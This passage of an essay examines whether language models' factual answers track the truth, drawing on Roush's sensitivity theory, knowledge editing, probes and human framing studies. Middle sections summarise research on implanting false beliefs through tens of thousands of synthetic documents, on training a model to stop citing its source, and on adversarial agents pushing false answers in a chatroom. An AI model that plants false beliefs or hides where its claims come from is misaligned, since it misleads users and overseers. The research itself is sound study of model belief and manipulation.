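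One of their examples shows that the chain can fail before training ends. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. The model's training data ran to September 2022, but Tuchel had left the club in 2020, so the answer was out of date even for that cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found the same problem in small OLMo 2 models. Asked about 18 facts that change regularly, the models gave some answers that were correct for their cutoff of about 2023 and others that were correct only for earlier years. In those cases, older texts had presumably outweighed newer ones.

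Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models identical questions about positions whose holder had changed after one model's training cutoff but before the other's. They had trained a probe on each model's internal activations to detect facts that had since changed. In all twelve pairs, a probe score from the earlier model had at least a 97.5% chance of being higher than one from the later model. Because the questions were identical, this difference must come from the models. But the earlier model was trained before the changes happened, so its probe can't have been detecting the changes themselves. It may have been detecting something that tends to precede a change, such as a coach's long tenure.

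Comparing models trained at different dates is the only one of the four tests in which the fact itself changes. However, it works only for facts that change, and the two models usually differ in other ways too. Even in a series built to the same design, the later models have been trained on text about many other events.

### Cases in which a stereotype misleads

A footballer's birthplace doesn't change, so the tester has to compare him with other people. She could choose 80 people born in Italy and 20 born elsewhere, all with Italian-sounding surnames, and match the two groups for fame so that the training data contains about as much text per person in both. She then asks the model whether each person was born in Italy.

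Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, gives a version of tracking that suits this test because it uses probabilities instead of possible worlds. With b(p) for "S believes p", S tracks p if both of these conditions hold:

- **Sensitivity:** P(¬b(p) | ¬p) > s
- **Adherence:** P(b(p) | p) > t

The first is the probability that S doesn't believe p, given that p is false. The second is the probability that S believes p, given that p is true. The thresholds s and t depend on how much the person judging S minds each kind of error. In Roush's theory, a true belief that tracks the truth is knowledge.

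Here is how two imaginary models might do on the hundred people:

| | Model that guesses from surnames | Model that recalls the person |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Italy" for the 80 born there | 80 | 76 |
| Says "Italy" for the 20 born elsewhere | 20 | 2 |
| Correct overall | 80% | 94% |
| Adherence | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The guessing model has perfect adherence and no sensitivity. Its overall score is respectable only because most of the people were born in Italy. If 99 of the 100 people had been born there, it would have scored 99%, probably under every wording. The other model counts as tracking birthplaces if both thresholds are 0.85, but not if they are 0.95. Its sensitivity is also uncertain because only 20 people were born elsewhere, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

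These figures only estimate what Roush defines. They measure how the model answers questions about other people, and the tester infers from those answers what it would have said about this footballer if he had been born in Argentina. The inference is weak if he is much more famous than those people, because the model might guess about them but know about him.

Another check removes information that a model would need to recall a fact. Fierro and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues that discards any fact a model can still get right when a critical part of the prompt is missing, since the model must then be guessing. A tester could keep the footballer's surname and invent a first name. If the model is just as confident that this imaginary person was born in Italy, the surname alone is enough to produce the answer. The model might still know where the real man was born, so this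 check is best used alongside the matched cases.

Popular beliefs can mislead a model in the same way as surnames, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected this if models learn falsehoods from what people write, because a larger model imitates its training texts more closely. Newer models do much better, but the result still shows that a model can follow its training texts accurately and get a fact wrong if many people have written something false.

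### Probability instead of closeness

Roush's version also helps with the world in which Germany moved its capital this morning. She argues that whether a situation matters for knowledge depends on how probable it is, not on how similar it is to the actual one. Suppose you are looking at a tree. The laws of physics allow a tiny cosmic ray to vaporise the tree and then look just like it. That world would be more like ours than one in which landscapers had cut down the tree and hauled it away. But we don't think the cosmic ray threatens your knowledge that there is a tree, because it is so improbable.

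If Berlin were not the capital of Germany, the most likely explanation would be that the country chose another city long ago, not that the capital moved this morning. The training data would then have named the other city, so the model's answer is highly sensitive to the truth. Its answer about who coaches a football club is not sensitive in this way, even if it is true. If that answer were false, the coach would probably have left after training ended, and the model would still give the same name.

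### Editing a single fact

Researchers can also bypass the texts and change a model's weights directly, which is known as knowledge editing. An influential early method was ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats one weight matrix in the model, W, as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads a name such as "Lionel Messi", it computes a list of numbers, k, which acts as the key. Multiplying W by k gives another list of numbers, which helps the model recall facts about him. To move Messi to a different club, the editor first finds a list v that would make the model name that club, and then replaces W with:

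W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

The editor picks u so that uᵀk = 1, which gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The key for Messi now produces the new information. Many choices of u do this, and the editor picks one that changes the results for other keys as little as possible.

An edit could change the model's output only for the exact sentence the editor had in mind, so researchers also check paraphrases. Fierro and colleagues point out that researchers often apply a double standard here. Researchers tend to count a model as knowing the old fact if it completes one sentence correctly, but they expect it to give the new fact even when the sentence is reworded.

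Later tests also check facts that follow from the edit, known as ripple effects. If an edit moves Messi to a different team, the model should also change its answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in. These tests matter for sensitivity because the edited model is supposed to stand in for the model we would have had if the fact had been different. That model would have been trained on text about his new league and country as well as his new team.

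### Training on documents about a false fact

A more realistic approach is to train the model on documents written as if a false fact were true. Slocum and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with two alternatives: stating the fact in the prompt as convincingly as possible, and editing the weights with a newer method called AlphaEdit. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

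- Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's training data ended.
- The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane.
- Gravity follows an inverse cube law.

For each fact, another model wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. The model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture.

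They then tested whether the model used the fact in other contexts. One model, which had learned that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the belief. In one, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it really believed, and in another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.

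AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting made the model use the fact widely, but the model tended to give it up when challenged. Training on documents produced beliefs that the model used widely and kept when challenged, except for the most absurd facts. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference. Even beliefs from document training could depend on the task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

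The variety of the documents mattered too. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of the same description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but was much less likely to use the fact in other contexts. Similarly, Pythia-410M learned its fictional capitals from one kind of sentence and could not produce them in a list.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a special tag stating the relevant fact. They then put new falsehoods in the tag, for example that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked questions such as how high above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted an answer as showing belief if it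 relied on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

Part of that rise may come from the model no longer mentioning its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model agreed with the supplied fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Someone who says "according to the notice, the museum is open" may believe it as firmly as someone who just says it's open. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, and they acknowledge that this could have taught it to hide the source without changing what it believed.

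*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether a belief has been implanted requires the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model believes something. Implanting beliefs therefore doesn't settle what counts as a belief.

### What an implanted belief shows

Sensitivity requires that the belief change when the fact does, but in all these experiments the belief changes while the fact stays the same. For example, researchers have produced a model that believes cakes don't bake at 350°F, when they still do. This shows that someone can make the model believe a falsehood, which is hardly evidence that its beliefs track the truth.

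If anything, such a result looks like a failure of adherence, since the model stops believing a fact that remains true. But it doesn't quite show that the original model fails adherence, because its users could not easily have been talking to a version whose weights someone had deliberately altered. Similarly, a person's knowledge of the capital of France isn't in doubt just because a hypnotist could remove it.

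Altered documents come closer to testing sensitivity than edits do, because they show that the model's answer depends on what it reads. They cover only the second half of the chain, however. The first half is whether people would have written something different if the fact had been different. In Roush's terms, let C mean that the texts reflect the fact's being false, and suppose that the fact influences the model only through the texts. Then:

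P(¬b(p) | ¬p) = P(C | ¬p) × P(¬b(p) | C) + P(¬C | ¬p) × P(¬b(p) | ¬C)

Suppose an experiment with altered documents shows that a model gives up a belief 95% of the time when the texts contradict it, and 5% of the time when they don't. If a country's capital had been a different city, the texts would almost certainly have been different too, with a probability of, say, 0.99. The model's sensitivity is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.94. For a popular misconception about history, the texts might have reflected the truth with a probability of only 0.3, so sensitivity falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. The experiment gives the same result in both cases because it measures only how the model responds to texts.

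Slocum and colleagues found little sign that the model trusted some sources more than others, as a careful reader could do to partly make up for bad texts. They rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known experts and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody in particular, and this made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the fact. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the fact clearly, so a model like this will track the truth only where the texts agree on it.

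A failed attempt to implant a belief is just as hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which facts a model would come to believe from how probable it rated them beforehand. The inverse cube law was hard to implant because it contradicted what the model had already read about gravity. If gravity did follow that law, physicists would have written about it for centuries, and the model would have learned it easily. The model's resistance to 40,000 false documents is therefore no evidence that its belief about gravity is insensitive.

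The training can also change more than the tester intended. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, whereas their own model kept most of that ability. If training a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F also makes it worse at identifying which companies exist, it is a poor substitute for a model trained in a world where cakes did bake at that temperature. Training two models from scratch on texts that differ only in the relevant fact would be better, but it would cost far more.

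### Which method to hold fixed

Nozick's condition concerns what someone would believe by the same method, and there is a dispute about how to include the method. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, compares two versions:

- **Method in the "if" part:** if p were false and S used method M to settle whether p, S would not believe p.
- **Method in the "then" part:** if p were false, S would not believe p by method M.

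Both versions give the right result for the grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. Zhao then changes the case so that her eyesight is too poor to reliably tell a healthy person from a sick one. If her grandson were ill, she would have only her family's word that he was well, so she would not believe it by sight. The second version therefore counts her belief as sensitive, although she is right only by luck. The first version correctly does not count it as sensitive, because an ill grandson would have looked well to her.

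The first version seems to give the wrong result in the case of Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a reliable chute and believes a moment later that it is in the basement. He seems to know this. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had got stuck, so his belief is insensitive under the first version. Under the second version it is sensitive, because if the bag weren't in the basement, it would more likely be because Ernie had never dropped it, and then he wouldn't believe it was there. Zhao concludes that neither version works in every case.

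Both versions give badly wrong results for a language model if its method includes its exact weights. Under the first version, we imagine that Bonn is the capital but keep the weights the model got from training on our own world's texts. The model still answers "Berlin", so its answer is insensitive, and the same reasoning makes every answer from memory insensitive. Under the second version, a different capital would have led to different weights, so the model could not have believed anything by the same method. Every answer is then sensitive, including the guess about the footballer, because even a few different articles would have changed the weights slightly.

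Roush does not always hold the method fixed. In her theory, one common reason to hold it fixed is that whether someone uses the method doesn't depend on whether p is true. By that rule, the weights should vary, because which city is the capital affects them, but the model's design and the way its developer collects texts should stay the same, because it doesn't affect those. The answer about Berlin then counts as sensitive and the guess about the footballer does not, which is reasonable.

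The drawback is that the tester now describes the method in two ways. She keeps the weights fixed when she rewords questions to test safety, but lets them vary when she tests sensitivity. She should therefore report the safety results as being about this model's answers and the sensitivity results as being about the process that produced the model.

Even with the weights allowed to vary, a model can't respond to anything that happens after its training ends. When asked for the capital of France, it is in much the same position as Ernie, or as a sailor who has been at sea for a month. The sailor surely still knows that Paris is the capital, because capitals hardly ever move. He may not know who coaches Paris Saint-Germain, and neither does a model answering from memory. If the model can look up the coach on the club's website, a tester can check its sensitivity as easily as with the museum's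 ticket price.

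## Stability inside the model and stability of its answers

Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can't produce it but recognises it as soon as a friend says it, and we would normally say that they knew it all along. A language model that answers "Paris" to one wording of a question and "Lyon" to another might similarly store the fact steadily and only sometimes fail to express it. If so, tests that look only at answers underestimate what models know, and testers should look inside the model as well.

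### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and score both answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An internal score can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external score does.

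One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs. Its probability of outputting "True" when asked whether each answer was right did so in five, and a probe trained on the model's activations did so in all eight.

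Across about 1,700 questions and three small models, the internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these successes could be luck, since random scores will sometimes put the right answer first. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so they showed that knowledge can be hidden, but not that it stays steady when the wording changes.

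Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appeared. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage. Two were in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

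GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without reasoning first. By reasoning, such models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled only 63% from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited pages.

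One favourable context is enough for a fact to count as encoded, much as Faghih and colleagues treat one correct paraphrase as a sign of latent knowledge. But a passage that leads up to the answer can also make it easier to guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

None of the 104 statistical tests showed a significant effect of phrasing. But the tests compared overall performance under two phrasings, so flips in opposite directions on different facts could have cancelled out. The results show that models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored, but not how often a change of wording is the cause.

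### The case for judging the answer

The tip-of-the-tongue comparison suits a model that says "I don't know" better than one that says "Lyon". Someone who can't recall a name usually notices, and doesn't confidently give a different one. A closer comparison for the second model is a doctor who knows the right dose of a drug but writes down the wrong one whenever the nurse phrases the question in a certain way. We might still say that the doctor knows the dose, but the nurse sees only the wrong figure and doesn't benefit from that knowledge.

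The two sides disagree about where the method of forming a belief ends. If the belief is an internal state, the model has formed it before decoding begins, and a wrong answer is like a slip of the tongue. If the answer itself expresses what the model believes on that occasion, the method covers everything that produces the answer, including the step from internal state to words. In that case, if the last step is unreliable, the belief is unsafe in the globalised sense.

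The first view needs evidence of the belief other than the answers, and researchers mostly look for it with probes.

### How a probe works

For each token, Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a standard way to train a probe on these numbers:

1. Give the model many statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
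2. Record the numbers at one layer for the last token of each statement. Call this list h.
3. Subtract the average list over all the training statements, which gives h̃.
4. Find a list of weights, w, that makes the following probability high for true statements and low for false ones:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h̃))

5. Test the probe on statements that it has not seen.

Here w·h̃ means multiplying each weight in w by the matching number in h̃ and adding the results. For example, if w = (2, −1) and h̃ = (1, 0.5), the sum is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. Researchers call w a truth direction.

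Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0 means the probe separates the statements perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that correlates with truth in the test statements, but not that the model uses this information or that the information is about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's probes, for example, failed on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that such failures depend on the layer. In some early layers of Llama, probes trained on statements without "not" had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones, but probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

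A probe can also score well by detecting which questions are easy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes predict a model's correctness better than features of the prompt alone, such as its wording and category. The probes did at most about 3 percentage points better, which was within the noise. A tester therefore needs to know how accurate predictions from the prompt alone would be.

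### Probes and reworded statements

A tester can check whether a truth direction survives a change of wording in two ways, which can give different results. She can apply a probe trained on the original statements to the reworded ones, or train a new probe on the reworded ones. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the model still has the information but represents it differently.

A probe can fail badly when it is reused unchanged on reworded questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports on models trained to give wrong answers. A direction found using the original TruthfulQA questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded in the same way, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Swapping individual words reduced performance about as much as translating the question into another language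 and back. The direction was probably tied to the original questions, and it should not be called the model's knowledge.

Poulis and colleagues made a simpler change, placing "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the truth direction in the new prompts was almost unrelated to the old one, and the old probes became much less accurate in some layers.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes on the altered text, which is a better test of the model itself. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. On simple statements, the AUC started at 0.96 or above and generally fell as the text became less like the model's training data. It fell about as steeply for questions the model answered correctly in their original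 form. Negation did little harm to the retrained probes, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes, not the models.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a brittle form, but their evidence is strongest for unusual text. Few people ask questions in the style of Yoda, and a typo in a city's name can remove information the model needs. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a more realistic test. Even so, their results are a good reason not to assume that a model's internal states are more stable than its answers.

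### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A longer context can reverse a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included examples in which the user told the model it was "opposite day", so that the probe would follow the facts even when the expected reply was false. They then gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god.

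The probe's readings were still roughly right for basic science but reversed for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects the role the model is playing, not a change in what it believes. If they are right, the probe was detecting what counts as true within the role and would not reveal what the model believes outside it.

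*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that below-chance probe accuracy does not show that a model has lost the distinction between true and false statements. A probe that is wrong every time still separates the two, so the information must be there. The paper recommends reporting results from both an unchanged probe and retrained ones before concluding that anything inside the model has changed.

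### A steady ranking behind unsteady answers

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a clear case in which a model's answers were much less stable than its internal judgments. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It answered YES all 1,200 times, although only half of the conclusions followed. A probe on the same model had an AUC of 0.96.

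The experiment measured a margin, the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO. Suppose this margin is about 6 when the conclusion follows and about 4 when it doesn't. The model ranks the conclusions correctly, but it always says YES because both margins are above zero. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 would correct every answer. In the experiment, the margin had an AUC of 0.89, and choosing a better threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

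Villuri and colleagues also tested five models, each with 18 combinations of wording, answer labels and option order. Accuracy depended closely on how far the margins had shifted from the threshold, while the quality of the ranking varied much less. In these tests, changing the prompt mostly affected how readily a model answered YES, and had less effect on how well it distinguished good conclusions from bad ones.

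A tester can see this without examining the model's internals, because the margin comes from the same scores that produce the answer. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues therefore argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

That conclusion doesn't fully explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. They compared rankings of answers to the same question, and a badly placed threshold doesn't affect a ranking. Recalling who made a bus may be a different problem from checking an argument. The ranking of conclusions also wasn't always steady. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters instead of words like YES and NO, larger models sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

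### P-StaT

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) applies the same change to a model's internal states and to its answers. Its test, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), draws on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that rational beliefs should survive small, justified changes in evidence. The paper tests 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

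The statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, each domain has two kinds that are neither:

- **Synthetic:** statements about invented things that the models should never have met, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."
- **Fictional:** statements about things from well-known stories, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

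In the probe version, Dies and colleagues train one probe to separate true statements from everything else, and a second in which the synthetic statements also count as true. They check which actually true statements the first probe accepts but the second rejects. In the prompt version, they ask the model whether a statement is true, false or neither, then ask again after showing it 100 synthetic statements. They repeat both versions with the fictional statements.

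The highest reported rates are 32.7% for probes and 36.3% for prompts, both with synthetic statements. These are shares of all the true statements tested, including those that the model or probe had not initially accepted. The rates are higher as shares of the judgments that could have been withdrawn. The percentages below pool all 16 models, and the first column and last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

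| Test | True statements accepted at first | Withdrawn after synthetic change, out of all true statements | Withdrawn after synthetic change, out of those accepted | Withdrawn after fictional change, out of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, probes | 94 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Medicines, probes | 77 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Words, probes | 70 | 32.7 | 47 | 6 |
| Cities, prompts | 61 | 36.3 | 59 | 43 |
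| Medicines, prompts | 41 | 27.1 | 66 | 60 |
| Words, prompts | 40 | 21.4 | 53 | 45 |

Synthetic statements caused more withdrawals than fictional ones in every row. Dies and colleagues conclude that judgments are least stable when they involve unfamiliar material. However, which domain looks least stable can depend on the denominator. With prompts, it is cities when withdrawals are measured as a share of all true statements, but medicines when they are measured as a share of the true statements accepted at first.

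P-StaT changes which statements count as true, so it is not a paraphrase test. In the probe version, only the labels used to train the probe change. The model stays the same, as do its activations for "Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich". A withdrawn judgment shows that the activations for real and invented definitions are hard to separate once the probe has to group them together. It isn't evidence that the model's own state is unstable.

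The prompt version changes the model's input, but a hundred lines about invented places are more like strange or misleading context than a rewording. The models also accepted only 40% to 61% of the true statements to begin with, and they had to answer by choosing a letter, so some of the changes may reflect a shift in which letter they tended to choose, like the shift towards YES that Villuri and colleagues found.

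### Private answers in a group discussion

A model can also say less in public than when asked privately. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, put ten copies of a model in a chatroom to discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the copies were adversaries that kept asserting the same plausible false answer.

After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent the question separately, hid its reply from the others, and treated that reply as the agent's private belief. Another model classified what each agent said in the chat as endorsing the false claim, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it. The study covered six models and three sets of questions.

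Without an adversary, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer in private. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three, agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns after they could have seen the claim, but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. In a discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, one agent privately gave the false answer, Orchies, both before and after it spoke, but in the chat it only asked why so many of the others had come across Amsterdam.

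Knowing more facts did not make a model more resistant. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. After a discussion with three adversaries, HY3 gave the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%. A tester who asked each question once, without the discussion, would have given the two models the same score.

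Huang and colleagues had told agents to answer the private question using both their knowledge and the discussion, so some might have reported the group's view. The researchers therefore asked them again for their own view. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers, and the share holding the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

However, the private answer is still an answer, not a reading of the model's activations. The agent produces it with the same weights and decoding as its public answer, after reading the last five rounds of chat. The weights don't change during the discussion, so the same model would presumably answer correctly again in a new conversation. The experiment shows that a model's private answers can be as vulnerable to pressure as its public ones, or more so, but it doesn't show what a probe of the activations would have found.

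### Four combinations

A model is stable inside if some reading of its internal state picks out the correct answer under every nearby wording of the question, and stable outside if it gives the correct answer under every such wording. One side in the dispute identifies belief with the internal state, and the other treats expression as part of the method.

| Inside | Outside | Verdict if belief is internal | Verdict if expression is part of the method |
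|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The belief passes | The answer passes |
| Stable | Unstable | The belief passes, but the model expresses it badly | The answer is fragile |
| Unstable | Stable | The belief fails, or the probe has missed it | The answer passes |
| Unstable | Unstable | The belief fails, unless the probe has missed it | The answer is fragile |

Passing means only that the model meets this test, since knowledge may require more than stability.

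The third combination is probably less common than failed probes make it look. A model computes its answer from its activations, so if the answer is reliably correct, the activations must contain the information that determines it. When a probe can't find this information, the most likely explanations are that it was trained on the wrong layer or that the model represents the fact differently under different wordings. Consistently correct answers are therefore better evidence of whether the model has the information than one failed probe.

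The two sides disagree mainly about the second combination. Those who locate belief inside the model can say that it knows the fact, as we say of someone with a name on the tip of her tongue. They can also point out that a model that has the information needs better retrieval or a better threshold, and that more training data on the same fact might not help. But a user who receives "Lyon" usually has no access to the probe.

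The disagreement becomes smaller if the probe is part of the system. A company could use a probe to choose between candidate answers, or adjust the threshold as Villuri and colleagues did. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and let the probe choose one, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The gain was modest partly because the correct answer was often missing from the samples. If a system includes a probe, the tester has to assess the whole system, as with a majority vote, using the answers that its users would see.

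## How stable human answers are

Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists and pollsters found that rewording a question can change people's answers. Few of us conclude from this that people know nothing. So before we treat a changed answer as evidence that a model lacks knowledge, we should ask how people would do on the same test.

### Classic experiments on wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was the choice of 72% of the students. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described by how many people would die, and only 22% chose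 the certain option. No student saw both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version.

In 1941, Donald Rugg reported asking one group of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and another group whether it should forbid them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% said the country should not allow the speeches, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The pollster Kathy Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, gives the figures as 75% and 54%. The two accounts would agree if about one person in six had no opinion and Frankovic's figures exclude them.

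Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran their own forbid/allow experiments in the 1970s and also tested a subtler change in wording. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak" in their town, and 71.7% said he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries (*Lack of replication or generalization?*, 2022). They found the difference again in the United States and four other countries, but not in the remaining six.

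Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem and Rugg's question with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found both effects again. But a forbid/allow difference doesn't appear for every topic. Frankovic describes a 1989 survey in which 34% of Americans would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. They then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other, using one verb for each group of nine students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed" and 31.8 mph for "contacted". The estimates were much less sensitive to the cars' actual speed, averaging 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph.

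In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one accident, and a week later Loftus and Palmer asked whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had earlier answered the "smashed" question said they had seen glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had answered the "hit" question and 6 of the 50 who had not estimated the speed.

### Opinions, estimates and settled facts

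Most of these results have little bearing on knowledge. Someone who prefers the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other has changed a preference, which can't be true or false, so safety doesn't apply to it. The same goes for opinions about speeches. An estimate of a car's speed can be false, but hardly anyone would say the students knew the speed. The question about broken glass is more like a question about the capital of France, although it concerned a four-second accident that the students had seen once.

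Some of the rewordings would also fail the criteria for a nearby case. "Forbid" may not be the exact opposite of "allow", because, as Frankovic suggests, allowing something can imply approving of it. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, raise a similar doubt about their own version of the disease problem. One wording states only how many people are saved, which a careful reader could take to mean at least 200, while the other states that 400 will die. A questioner who says the cars "smashed" into each other gives the witness some evidence that the crash was violent. Loftus and Palmer think witnesses merge such information with what they saw until they can't tell the two apart.

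None of these experiments measured how often people who know a fact get it wrong when someone rewords the question. We would need that rate to compare people with a model that switches from "Paris" to "Lyon".

### Recalling a fact under one cue and missing it under another

Memory failures are a closer match. Koriat (1993) asks how someone with a word on the tip of her tongue can tell that she knows it. A different cue may help, so a man who can't say who wrote *Middlemarch* might name the book when asked what George Eliot wrote. But such failures usually end in "I don't know", so they violate adherence rather than safety.

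People also make outright mistakes about things they seem to know. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can correctly explain the difference between odd and even numbers often mistake a number like 798 for an odd one. They presumably would not make this mistake with 400.

Some changes in people's answers may resemble random sampling. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that a person choosing between two answers draws a sample of ways of thinking about the question from memory. The more consistently the sample supports one answer, the more confident she feels, so her confidence reflects how likely she would be to choose the same answer with a new sample. If this is right, her hesitation is a useful warning that her answer might have been different.

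### People and models on the same questions

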